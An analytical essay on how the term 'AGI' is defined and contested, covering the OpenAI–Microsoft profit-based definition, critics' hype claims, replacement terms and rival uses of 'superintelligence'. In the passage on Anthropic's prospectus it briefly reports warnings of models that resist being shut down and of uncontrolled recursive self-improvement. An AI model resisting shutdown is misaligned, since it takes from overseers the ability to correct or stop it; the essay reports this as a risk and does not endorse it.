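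The institute also thinks the promise sustains investment. Bigger models need more chips, a handful of companies control most of them, and there is always a reason to buy more if AGI is near. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI a "marketing tool and investment pitch", and Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* refers to "faith-based investment strategies". In Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Eryk Salvaggio sees "a lot of utility in that vagueness", since people who never define AGI can do what they like in its name.

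This case is weakened because much of its evidence doesn't involve the term "AGI". Hanna and Bender cite California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that "AI" could help with traffic and homelessness. The AI Now Institute draws a parallel with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money. Fear of Japan and hopes of new weapons drove the programme, which the institute considers a failure, and hardly anybody had heard of "AGI" at the time. Hanna and Bender think "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketing departments overused it. If so, companies could presumably make the same promise under another name.

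### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the best-documented case of money shaping a definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist.

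The Charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute like that. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete one the year before, according to Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI*. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. The systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

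The figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not from any theory of intelligence. It also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

| Date | Arrangement | What OpenAI could gain from Microsoft by reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology | Freedom from Microsoft's rights |
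| 2023 | AGI requires the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same, but probably not for years |
| October 2025 | Independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI | An earlier end to some of Microsoft's rights, if the experts agreed |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence runs to 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" | Apparently nothing |

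Willison infers from the last of these phrases that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's inference.

Hanna and Bender rightly cite the $100 billion definition as one that suits the companies' economic arrangements. But it is poor evidence that OpenAI used AGI as hype, because the companies never published the agreement and the definition made it harder for OpenAI to say it had achieved AGI.

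Two companies with opposite interests in the meaning of "AGI" ended the clause that depended on the term and agreed on dates instead. That is better evidence that the term is vague than an executive's complaint on television, although the change was part of a larger deal and the companies may have had other reasons for it.

### Tegmark and Adler

In August 2025, soon after Altman dismissed the term on CNBC, Fortune asked several people about the industry's sudden reticence. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports the view of Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. Tegmark thought Altman was helping OpenAI avoid regulation without slowing its work on stronger models, rather than showing scientific humility. He thought it was "smarter for them" to talk about AGI only in private with investors,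 and compared this to "a cocaine salesman saying that it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug".

AI companies might make AGI harder for legislators to restrict by insisting that nobody knows what it is. But a law could list abilities or set a limit on computing power, much as drug laws list substances, and it would then apply whatever OpenAI called its models.

In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said people shouldn't forget that some AI companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human. He said AI hadn't reached that level yet, but "whatever you call this, it's dangerous and demands real seriousness." He didn't accuse anyone of bad faith.

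Tegmark's accusation fails if Altman sincerely thought the term was useless, but Adler's warning doesn't depend on what Altman thought or on whether "AGI" is a good term. Someone could agree with Adler and still drop the term, as long as people kept watching what the companies were building.

The critics also disagree with one another. The AI Now Institute thinks that warnings of existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) promote the industry by making flawed products look all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. On that view, Tegmark's warnings have been helping the companies he accuses. Hanna and Bender think that talking about AGI helped companies avoid regulation, but Tegmark thinks that not talking about it helps them do so.

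Both could be right, since a legislator might leave the companies alone if promised that America will get AGI before China, but interfere if warned about AGI. Companies would then want to spread the promise without the warning. But if a company's talk of AGI and its silence about AGI both count as evidence of the same motive, neither is very strong evidence.

### Did the statements follow the money?

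Goldman links the change of tone mainly to GPT-5, which "landed with a thud" in early August 2025. A company whose new product disappoints people has an obvious reason to disparage the standard they judged it by. But Altman had made much the same complaint the previous November, so he didn't invent it in response to GPT-5's reception.

Sam Altman's statements in January 2025 are harder to defend. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and in the same month he told Bloomberg that AGI had become a very sloppy term. His confidence is odd if he doesn't think the term has a clear meaning. He may have had his own definition in mind, but he could have published it.

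OpenAI has talked about AGI publicly, not only to investors as Tegmark's theory predicts. Altman told Forbes in February 2026 that the company had basically built AGI, then took back most of the claim, and Brockman welcomed everybody to the AGI era in September. The Microsoft clause had apparently ended four months before Brockman's statement, so his claim couldn't cause a contract dispute. The clause was still in force in February, when Nadella told Forbes that the industry was nowhere near AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose rights if he was wrong.

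The timing of Brockman's remark is weak evidence of his motive. He made it at a product launch, when a company has a new model to talk about, so he would probably have chosen the same day whether he believed what he said or only wanted to sell the product.

Evidence from inside OpenAI is more useful. Its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", which at least shows that the sales department used the term. Goldman also cites a report in *Wired* that OpenAI staff debated whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because the paper might make it harder for the company to declare that it had achieved AGI. If that's accurate, some people at OpenAI saw a clear measure of progress as a possible commercial problem. Of the evidence here, this report comes closest to showing that OpenAI benefited from the term's vagueness.

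Other people stood to gain from the new reluctance to talk about AGI. Daniel Saks, whose company Landbase sells AI agents, told Goldman that the future lay in separate models that are superhuman in particular fields. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist of a digital health company, said that promoters of AGI drew resources away from more concrete applications. Both would presumably benefit if investors moved their money from general systems to specialised ones.

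### What Anthropic told investors

Companies tend to choose their words more carefully when investors can sue over them. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 and published a version on 26 October, before a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion.

In its prospectus, Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" in terms of "advanced AI" that benefits humanity. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" and quotes a warning that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes more specific dangers, including models that resist being shut down. Anthropic also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

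None of these widely quoted passages contains "AGI" or "powerful AI", the term Dario Amodei prefers. But the prospectus is more than 300 pages long and may use or define either term elsewhere, so citing it as proof that Anthropic has dropped them would be premature.

Anthropic's 2021 incorporation document commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman's complaints came years later, so Anthropic can't have adopted the term "advanced AI" in response to them.

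In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says the best way to start discussing AI's risks is by "being precise about what level of AI we are talking about". The phrase "sufficiently advanced" is less exact than he recommends, as it leaves open what the systems have to be able to do. That probably suits a prospectus, because a broad warning covers more of what investors might later complain about.

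In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot in the filing. In his view, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats making AI behave as intended as a routine problem, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can. Yet he identifies recursive self-improvement as its core business plan, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic also cites an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low.

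Anthropic can make either of these claims without the word "AGI", so critics of hype shouldn't expect hype to disappear along with the word. The warnings count against a general version of Tegmark's suspicion, because a company can avoid saying "AGI" in a passage and still tell the public that its products might be catastrophic.

It's debatable how much the warnings reveal about Anthropic's beliefs. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for years talk of existential risk did Anthropic little harm and helped its brand, whereas the company can be liable for what it says in a prospectus. That's a good reason to take the filing more seriously than a blog post. But a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk than for including an unnecessary one, and Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are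 common. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a warning that the damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure. Anthropic evidently thinks such an event is possible enough to mention, but investors can't infer from the warning how likely the company thinks it is.

### What a motive can show

If someone benefits from keeping or dropping the term "AGI", that is a reason to check their claims independently, but it doesn't make those claims false.

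The same reasoning applies to Altman. Suppose calling AGI a useless term helped OpenAI whether or not the term was useful, so there was a 90% chance he would say it in either case. Hearing him say it should then not change your opinion. His remark would be evidence against the claim only if he were more likely to make it when it was false.

Nobody has to rely on his word, because anyone can compare the definitions. Likewise, whether AGI is a long way off depends on the technology, not on who benefits from saying so. The AI Now Institute does cite evidence about the technology, an AAAI survey in which 84% of respondents said that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve AGI. But those were opinions from before March 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

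The critics also have aims of their own, though this doesn't make them wrong. Hanna and Bender's article recommends their book *The AI Con*, Tegmark's institute campaigns for regulation, and Brennan and colleagues address their report to people challenging corporate power.

Documents showing that a company chose or changed its definition of "AGI" to suit a deal would support the accusation that the term serves those who sell it, and the Microsoft agreement is already one example. It would be harder to show that the word itself attracts money. Researchers could compare how much investors paid for companies that promised AGI and for similar companies that promised only better products, but the two groups may differ in other ways too.

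Tegmark's accusation needs evidence about lobbying, and Goldman's article includes none. It would be damning if OpenAI told investors that AGI was two years away while telling legislators that nobody knew what the word meant, or if it used the term's vagueness to get a safety test removed from a bill. A company that gave up the word and accepted a clear test in its place would be hard to accuse of evasion. Altman didn't offer such a test on CNBC, although OpenAI already had its own five-level scale.

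## What terms have been proposed instead?

A company that stopped talking about AGI would still need some way to say what it was building and how close it had got. Several replacements are already in use, and they differ mainly in what a system has to do to qualify. It might have to change the world, have a list of abilities, do a particular job, make money, do science, or just handle many kinds of task. (Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which LeCun and his co-authors prefer, depends on how quickly a system learns, and some companies have moved to "superintelligence".)

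### Transformative AI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and had to explain what sort of AI it meant. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its head, Karnofsky (2016), proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

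He avoided "AGI" because AI might change the world that much without being general. A system that could read the scientific literature, think of new hypotheses and design experiments to test them might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, even if it was poor at most other things. A funder watching only for AGI would miss it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that "AGI" and "human-level AI" imply that we should worry mainly about systems that are human-like or very general.

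The broader term also affected Karnofsky's forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, partly because he saw many routes to it, including some that didn't require machines to copy most of what the brain does.

Karnofsky admitted that the comparison with past revolutions left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it met at least one of three conditions:

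- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a change, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

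The condition about jobs is the easiest to check in advance, because it depends on what AI could do rather than on what happens afterwards. It also refers specifically to the jobs of 2016, which avoids one of Altman's objections to defining AGI by work, that the nature of work keeps changing.

We would have to wait to find out whether AI had met the other two conditions. A Lancashire weaver in 1780 could see that somebody had built a cotton mill nearby, but could hardly have known that it was part of an industrial revolution. The detailed definition can also conflict with the simple one. If AI could do most jobs but governments banned it from doing them, it would meet the condition about jobs without transforming anything. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the simple one too.

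"Transformative" is also an ordinary word that people apply to much smaller changes. Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining that it meant an extremely large change and distinguishing this from talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

Above all, the term "transformative AI" leaves out what the AI can do. Someone who hears that transformative AI is ten years away can't tell whether to prepare for unemployment, a police state or many new medicines.

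### Powerful AI

Dario Amodei gave his reasons for disliking "AGI" in a footnote to an essay of October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, called it an imprecise term that had "gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and he defined powerful AI with a list of six properties:

| Property | What it requires | Can anyone check it in advance? |
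|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch | Partly. A new proof is a clear test, but "most relevant fields" is not |
| Interfaces | Can do whatever a person can do remotely with text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and do it better than the most capable humans | Yes, by giving it remote work, though the best humans are expensive to hire for comparison |
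| Autonomy | Works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Yes, with tasks of known length |
| Physical reach | Has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Yes |
| Scale and speed | The resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person | Yes, by counting chips and timing the model |
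| Coordination | The copies can work separately or collaborate as people do | Only on a small scale, until somebody runs millions of them |

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Specifying the number of copies improves on most definitions of AGI, which leave it out. A million brilliant scientists working day and night could change a whole field far more than one could. Gubrud made much the same point in 1997. The speed requirement adds less to the definition, because Amodei thought that AI already worked roughly that fast in 2024.

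The intelligence requirement is the least precise. Amodei names programming, mathematics and engineering among the relevant fields, but none of them has a Nobel Prize. He also doesn't say how to judge a system that proves famous theorems but writes dull novels, so uneven capabilities are a problem for his term, as they are for AGI.

Amodei's standard is also higher than most definitions of AGI, since the system has to outperform the most capable humans. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, treats "powerful AI" as Anthropic's name for superintelligence. If that's right, the company has chosen a milder term for a more ambitious target. The term is probably too mild, because a reader who hasn't seen Amodei's list could easily think that any good chatbot qualifies.

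In January 2026 Amodei repeated the list almost word for word and said that his "civilizational concerns" are about AI at this level. In June he predicted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI would probably arrive if AI kept improving with more computing power for only another year or two. But the law he proposed there doesn't rely on the term. Companies would have to submit a model for outside testing if it exceeded a limit on computing power, and the testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

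His autumn essays also rely on narrower ideas. In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried mainly about recursive self-improvement. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still used "powerful AI" in passing but wanted legislation to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he means AI building its successor without human involvement. He would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

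Amodei uses "powerful AI" to describe the future he expects, and uses more specific standards when he writes rules that somebody would have to enforce. An inspector could find out how much computing power a company had used, but would struggle to decide whether its model was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI has set itself a target defined by a job. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the later target as AI that could handle whole research projects by itself.

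OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company now had its intern, a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI kept March 2028 as the target for an "automated AI researcher", which would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Fortune (2026) adds that the automated researcher could set its own research questions.

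A job is a more concrete target than "general intelligence", because most people know roughly what an intern does and an employer can see whether the work gets done. But the definition includes the phrase "under human direction", and OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows this, but an intern who needs so much help with a day's work may not be much use on a project of several days. OpenAI also calls its measurements preliminary, and an AI program judged which tasks had succeeded.

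Another figure got more attention. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If somebody runs four agents for eight hours and three produce nothing useful, that still counts as four workdays.

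OpenAI hasn't published a test that the full AI researcher must pass by March 2028, but its account of what people still do suggests one. In that account, people set research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An AI that did the first two as well as OpenAI's senior scientists do would be a researcher in the usual sense.

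This would be harder to measure than the amount of code an agent writes. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, high-level planning was only a tiny fraction. But a research director can decide in one sentence what a team will do for the next six months, so the fraction could stay tiny even after AI had taken over the planning.

The term leaves out every other kind of work, such as law and nursing. That may be reasonable, since the job it covers is the one that could lead to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely.

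A more serious weakness is that OpenAI chose the target, measured its own results and announced success in the month it had promised. The company also has not replaced "AGI" with the new term. Its announcement begins with the hope that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

### Artificial capable intelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that a test should measure what AI can do in the world rather than how human it appears. According to Fortune (2023), the system would have to come up with a product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and sell the result.

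He called the ability to do such complex tasks independently "artificial capable intelligence", or ACI. Information Age quoted him as saying "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such". According to Gizmodo, he wanted researchers to focus on near-term developments instead of AGI.

The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reported at the time that Suleyman expected AI to be creating and selling products by itself within two years. He first presented ACI as something to discuss instead of AGI. In January 2026 he still described it as the next big milestone, but now as one "on the way to" AGI, according to Agarwal (2026) in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. He also specified that the system had to make the money legally.

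The test is clear, and anyone with $100,000 can run it, but a single success could be luck. A fair bet of $100,000 that pays ten times the stake has a one in ten chance of returning $1 million. If a company made twenty independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sales don't depend purely on chance, but a toy can become a craze for reasons nobody could have predicted. The company would therefore have to say in advance how many attempts it would make, and report the failures too.

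The result would also depend on competition, not only on the AI's ability. The first AI system that could find a neglected product and market it well might make a lot of money. If every shopkeeper then bought the same system, they would all find the same products and undercut one another, and most would fail the test with software that had passed it earlier.

The test leaves out any ability that doesn't make money quickly. A system could fail it and still be able to prove theorems, teach children to read or break into a power station.

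### STEM-level AGI

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns advanced AI could kill everyone, wanted a term for the abilities they consider dangerous. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), MIRI's Rob Bensinger used "STEM-level AGI" for AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

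Bensinger chose science because human brains can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. Whatever allows this seems to be general, unlike skill at chess. A machine with the same ability could also invent technologies, including weapons, that nobody had planned for. Goldfeder and colleagues drew on the same evolutionary history but concluded that humans are specialised.

Bensinger's definition is close to Amodei's "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", but sets a lower bar: the system has to match human scientists, not surpass the best of them. He also keeps the term "AGI" but narrows its meaning, which answers the complaint that it is vague.

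Testers could look for STEM-level AGI in advance by giving a system unsolved problems from many sciences. The proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem would be evidence of this kind, though from only one field. But Bensinger means the underlying capacity, so a poor result wouldn't settle the question. A system might fail at physics only because it hadn't learned any, as a clever person might. The term also leaves out skills such as persuasion and running a business, which could be dangerous or valuable without any new science.

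### General-purpose AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the support of over 30 countries, focuses mainly on "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term includes the chatbots people already use, so using it doesn't require predicting when such AI will arrive.

The term "general-purpose" suits a report meant to assess the evidence about existing systems and the risks they might soon pose. Governments that disagree about whether AGI is possible can still agree that a program that writes code, translates letters and answers medical questions is general-purpose.

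The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A company can estimate the number of calculations before it starts training.

"General-purpose AI" describes only breadth, so it covers both a 2023 chatbot that got simple sums wrong and a future system that outperformed every scientist alive. Someone who replaced "AGI" with "general-purpose AI" in a forecast would be predicting something that had already happened.

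### How the terms compare

A good replacement should be clear, so that two people who use it mean the same thing. Testers should be able to measure it in advance, and companies should find it hard to redefine when they have something to sell. It should also refer to a change that matters. These ratings are rough judgements, with the usual loose use of "AGI" for comparison:

| Term | Clear? | Measurable in advance? | Hard to redefine for gain? | Tied to a change that matters? |
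|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | No, it has several meanings | Under some definitions | No | Depends on the definition |
| Transformative AI | Partly: the size of the change is clear, but not the kind | Mostly not, except for the condition about jobs | Partly: "transformative" is easy to dilute, but an industrial revolution is hard to fake | Yes, by definition |
| Powerful AI | Mostly: there is a published list | Partly | Partly: the list hasn't changed since 2024, but its author runs an AI company | Yes, if the copies can do what the list requires |
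| Automated AI researcher | Partly: OpenAI has defined the intern better than the researcher | Yes, for people with access to the company's data | No, OpenAI marks its own work | Yes, it could start recursive self-improvement |
| Artificial capable intelligence | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if companies have to report every attempt | Weakly |
| STEM-level AGI | Mostly | Partly, because a failure may only show a lack of training | Mostly: the writers who use it don't sell AI | Yes, new technologies and weapons |
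| General-purpose AI | Mostly, though "a wide variety" has no exact limit | Yes, and it already exists | Mostly: there is little prestige in claiming it | No |

Terms that can be measured before an important change happens tend to be less closely tied to that change. It would be easy to check whether an AI had made $1 million, but we would learn little from the result about what happens to science or jobs. "Transformative AI" is certain to matter only because its definition includes the change, and by the time anyone can confirm the change, it is too late to prepare for it.

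The automated AI researcher comes closest to passing both tests, and its worst rating is the easiest to improve. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Evaluators with that access could agree with OpenAI on a test well before March 2028, then decide for themselves whether the company's system had passed.

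## Is "superintelligence" a better term?

Companies that tired of "AGI" could turn to "superintelligence", a grander term already in use. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". Since superintelligence was expected to come after AGI, it was the obvious next target when Altman decided that AGI had already passed.

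That description is a poor substitute for "AGI", since nobody can apply it without knowing what AGI is. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had defined AGI as "generally smarter than humans", so both terms referred to machines smarter than people and differed only by the word "dramatically".

People now use "superintelligence" for at least three things: a level of ability far above any human's, a product that a company promises its customers, and AI of any kind.

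### A level far above people

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, defined the term more strictly, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and keep control of it.

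Kahn asked which people and which things Legg's definition of AGI referred to. The signatories' definition of superintelligence specifies the people, because the machine has to beat all of them, and it comes close to specifying the things. It also makes false claims easier to refute. Anyone who calls Astra superintelligent in the signatories' sense has to explain why it forgets what it learned in yesterday's session, when any new employee would remember.

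"Significantly" and "essentially all" are still vague. Most people would probably still call a system superintelligent if it designed drugs and ran companies far better than anyone alive but told mediocre jokes. They might hesitate if it also couldn't tell when a customer was upset or pick up the habits of a new office. Uneven capabilities could therefore blur this boundary too. Geoffrey Irving's comparison of AGI to the Bay Area suggests that "superintelligence" may seem clear partly because AI is still far from it, just as "AGI" seemed clear when AI was further from it.

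The best argument for "superintelligence" is that it names the level of ability that people have in mind when they warn about human extinction. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, says the word means AI that is vastly superhuman and so very difficult, if not impossible, to control, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. By contrast, Google DeepMind's researchers suggested that AGI must at least match the median adult. One machine at that level would not be especially hard to outwit, though millions of fast copies might be.

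The term is less useful for deciding when to act. The signatories want to stop the development of superintelligence, so a regulator would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it. Some dangers could also arise much earlier, since recursive self-improvement might begin with a system too narrow to meet the definition.

### A product for everyone

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that his company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly for now but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. He wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work. He accepted that superintelligence could bring new safety risks. *Zuckerberg* (2025), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, noted that he didn't explain exactly what he meant by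 "superintelligence", as opposed to ordinary AI.

By the following summer he had told investors that Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (South, 2026, *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*). In October 2026, as Meta set out to raise nearly $100 billion by selling stock, he said that Muse, the company's existing line of AI models, "is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone" (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*).

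In November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier proposed the $1 million test. He said the team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes several large technology companies that had started superintelligence units or renamed existing units to include the word. Also that November, OpenAI warned that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without robust ways to align and control it.

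"Personal" describes who gets the AI, and "humanist" describes whose interests it serves. Neither adjective indicates how capable the AI has to be, and neither does "superintelligence" unless it is defined.

If Zuckerberg meant the word in the signatories' sense, his promise would be alarming, because billions of people, including criminals and dictators, would each be able to use a system smarter than every living expert. He more likely means a very good assistant. But then Meta can announce that it has delivered personal superintelligence with whichever version of Muse it likes, and critics already complain that companies can announce AGI in the same way.

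### Another name for AI

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the Security Council the next day. Later that week, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the new US term evidently meant AI.

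On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Zuckerberg said it was meant to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way we intended", according to NDTV's *"Much Bigger...": Trump Announces US To Rename AI To 'Super Intelligence'*. He sounds like he is describing products people already use rather than machines that surpass everyone.

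That evening Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The order doesn't apply to statutes, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full.

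The order's stated justification for the change is that today's technologies far exceed what anyone envisioned when the field got its name. That might be a reason to rename the most advanced systems, but the order applies the new name to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. This includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, so the US government's definition of Super Intelligence covers spam filters, which nearly all definitions of AGI exclude.

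The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities the order describes, and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A narrower definition could make "Super Intelligence" a name for unusually capable systems again.

As a synonym for AI, the term is no vaguer than "AI" was, but this use makes its older meaning harder to convey. A federal report on the safety of Super Intelligence could be about a chatbot that helps people renew their passports or about human extinction, and officials who want to discuss extinction have lost the obvious word for its possible cause. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) makes a similar complaint. It also mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligence,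 with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A bill can define its own terms, but a voter who has heard the government call all AI "super intelligence" could reasonably think that this one would ban ChatGPT.

According to Hindustan Times, the renaming is meant to improve public opinion of AI. The newspaper cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. "Superintelligence" is an odd choice for this purpose, because people who worry about AI were already using the word for the kind of AI they feared most.

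Only some companies have followed the government. On third-quarter earnings calls, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk switched from "AI" to "superintelligence", while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI", according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. finanzen.at's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Now a "Super Intelligence" Company* (2026) reports that SpaceX also renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence" in its quarterly report. Jensen Huang, who had announced three weeks before the order that AGI had arrived, adopted the new word on X. Zuckerberg can't have got the word from Trump, though, since The Free Press Journal points out that Meta had used it since June 2025. The newspaper also reports no explicit agreement among the companies to rename AI.

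These rough ratings apply the same four tests as the comparison of other replacements:

| Use of "superintelligence" | Clear? | Measurable in advance? | Hard to redefine for gain? | Tied to a change that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A level far above people (the Statement) | Mostly, at least from a distance | Partly: people can refute a false claim more easily than confirm a true one | Mostly, if speakers keep to the published definition | Yes |
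| A product (Meta and Microsoft) | No | No | No | Only if the product reaches the level in the Statement |
| Any AI (the executive order) | Yes, it borrows a legal definition | Yes, and it already exists | Partly: the government can change the definition | No |

"Superintelligence" as the signatories use it is clearer than "AGI" as people loosely use it. But a speaker who just says "superintelligence" may now mean any of the three senses, which have less in common than the meanings of "AGI" do. No shared idea connects a spam filter with a machine that outperforms all humans, so "superintelligence" is now closer than "AGI" ever was to a word with unrelated meanings, such as "bank".

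### Altman and Brockman's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

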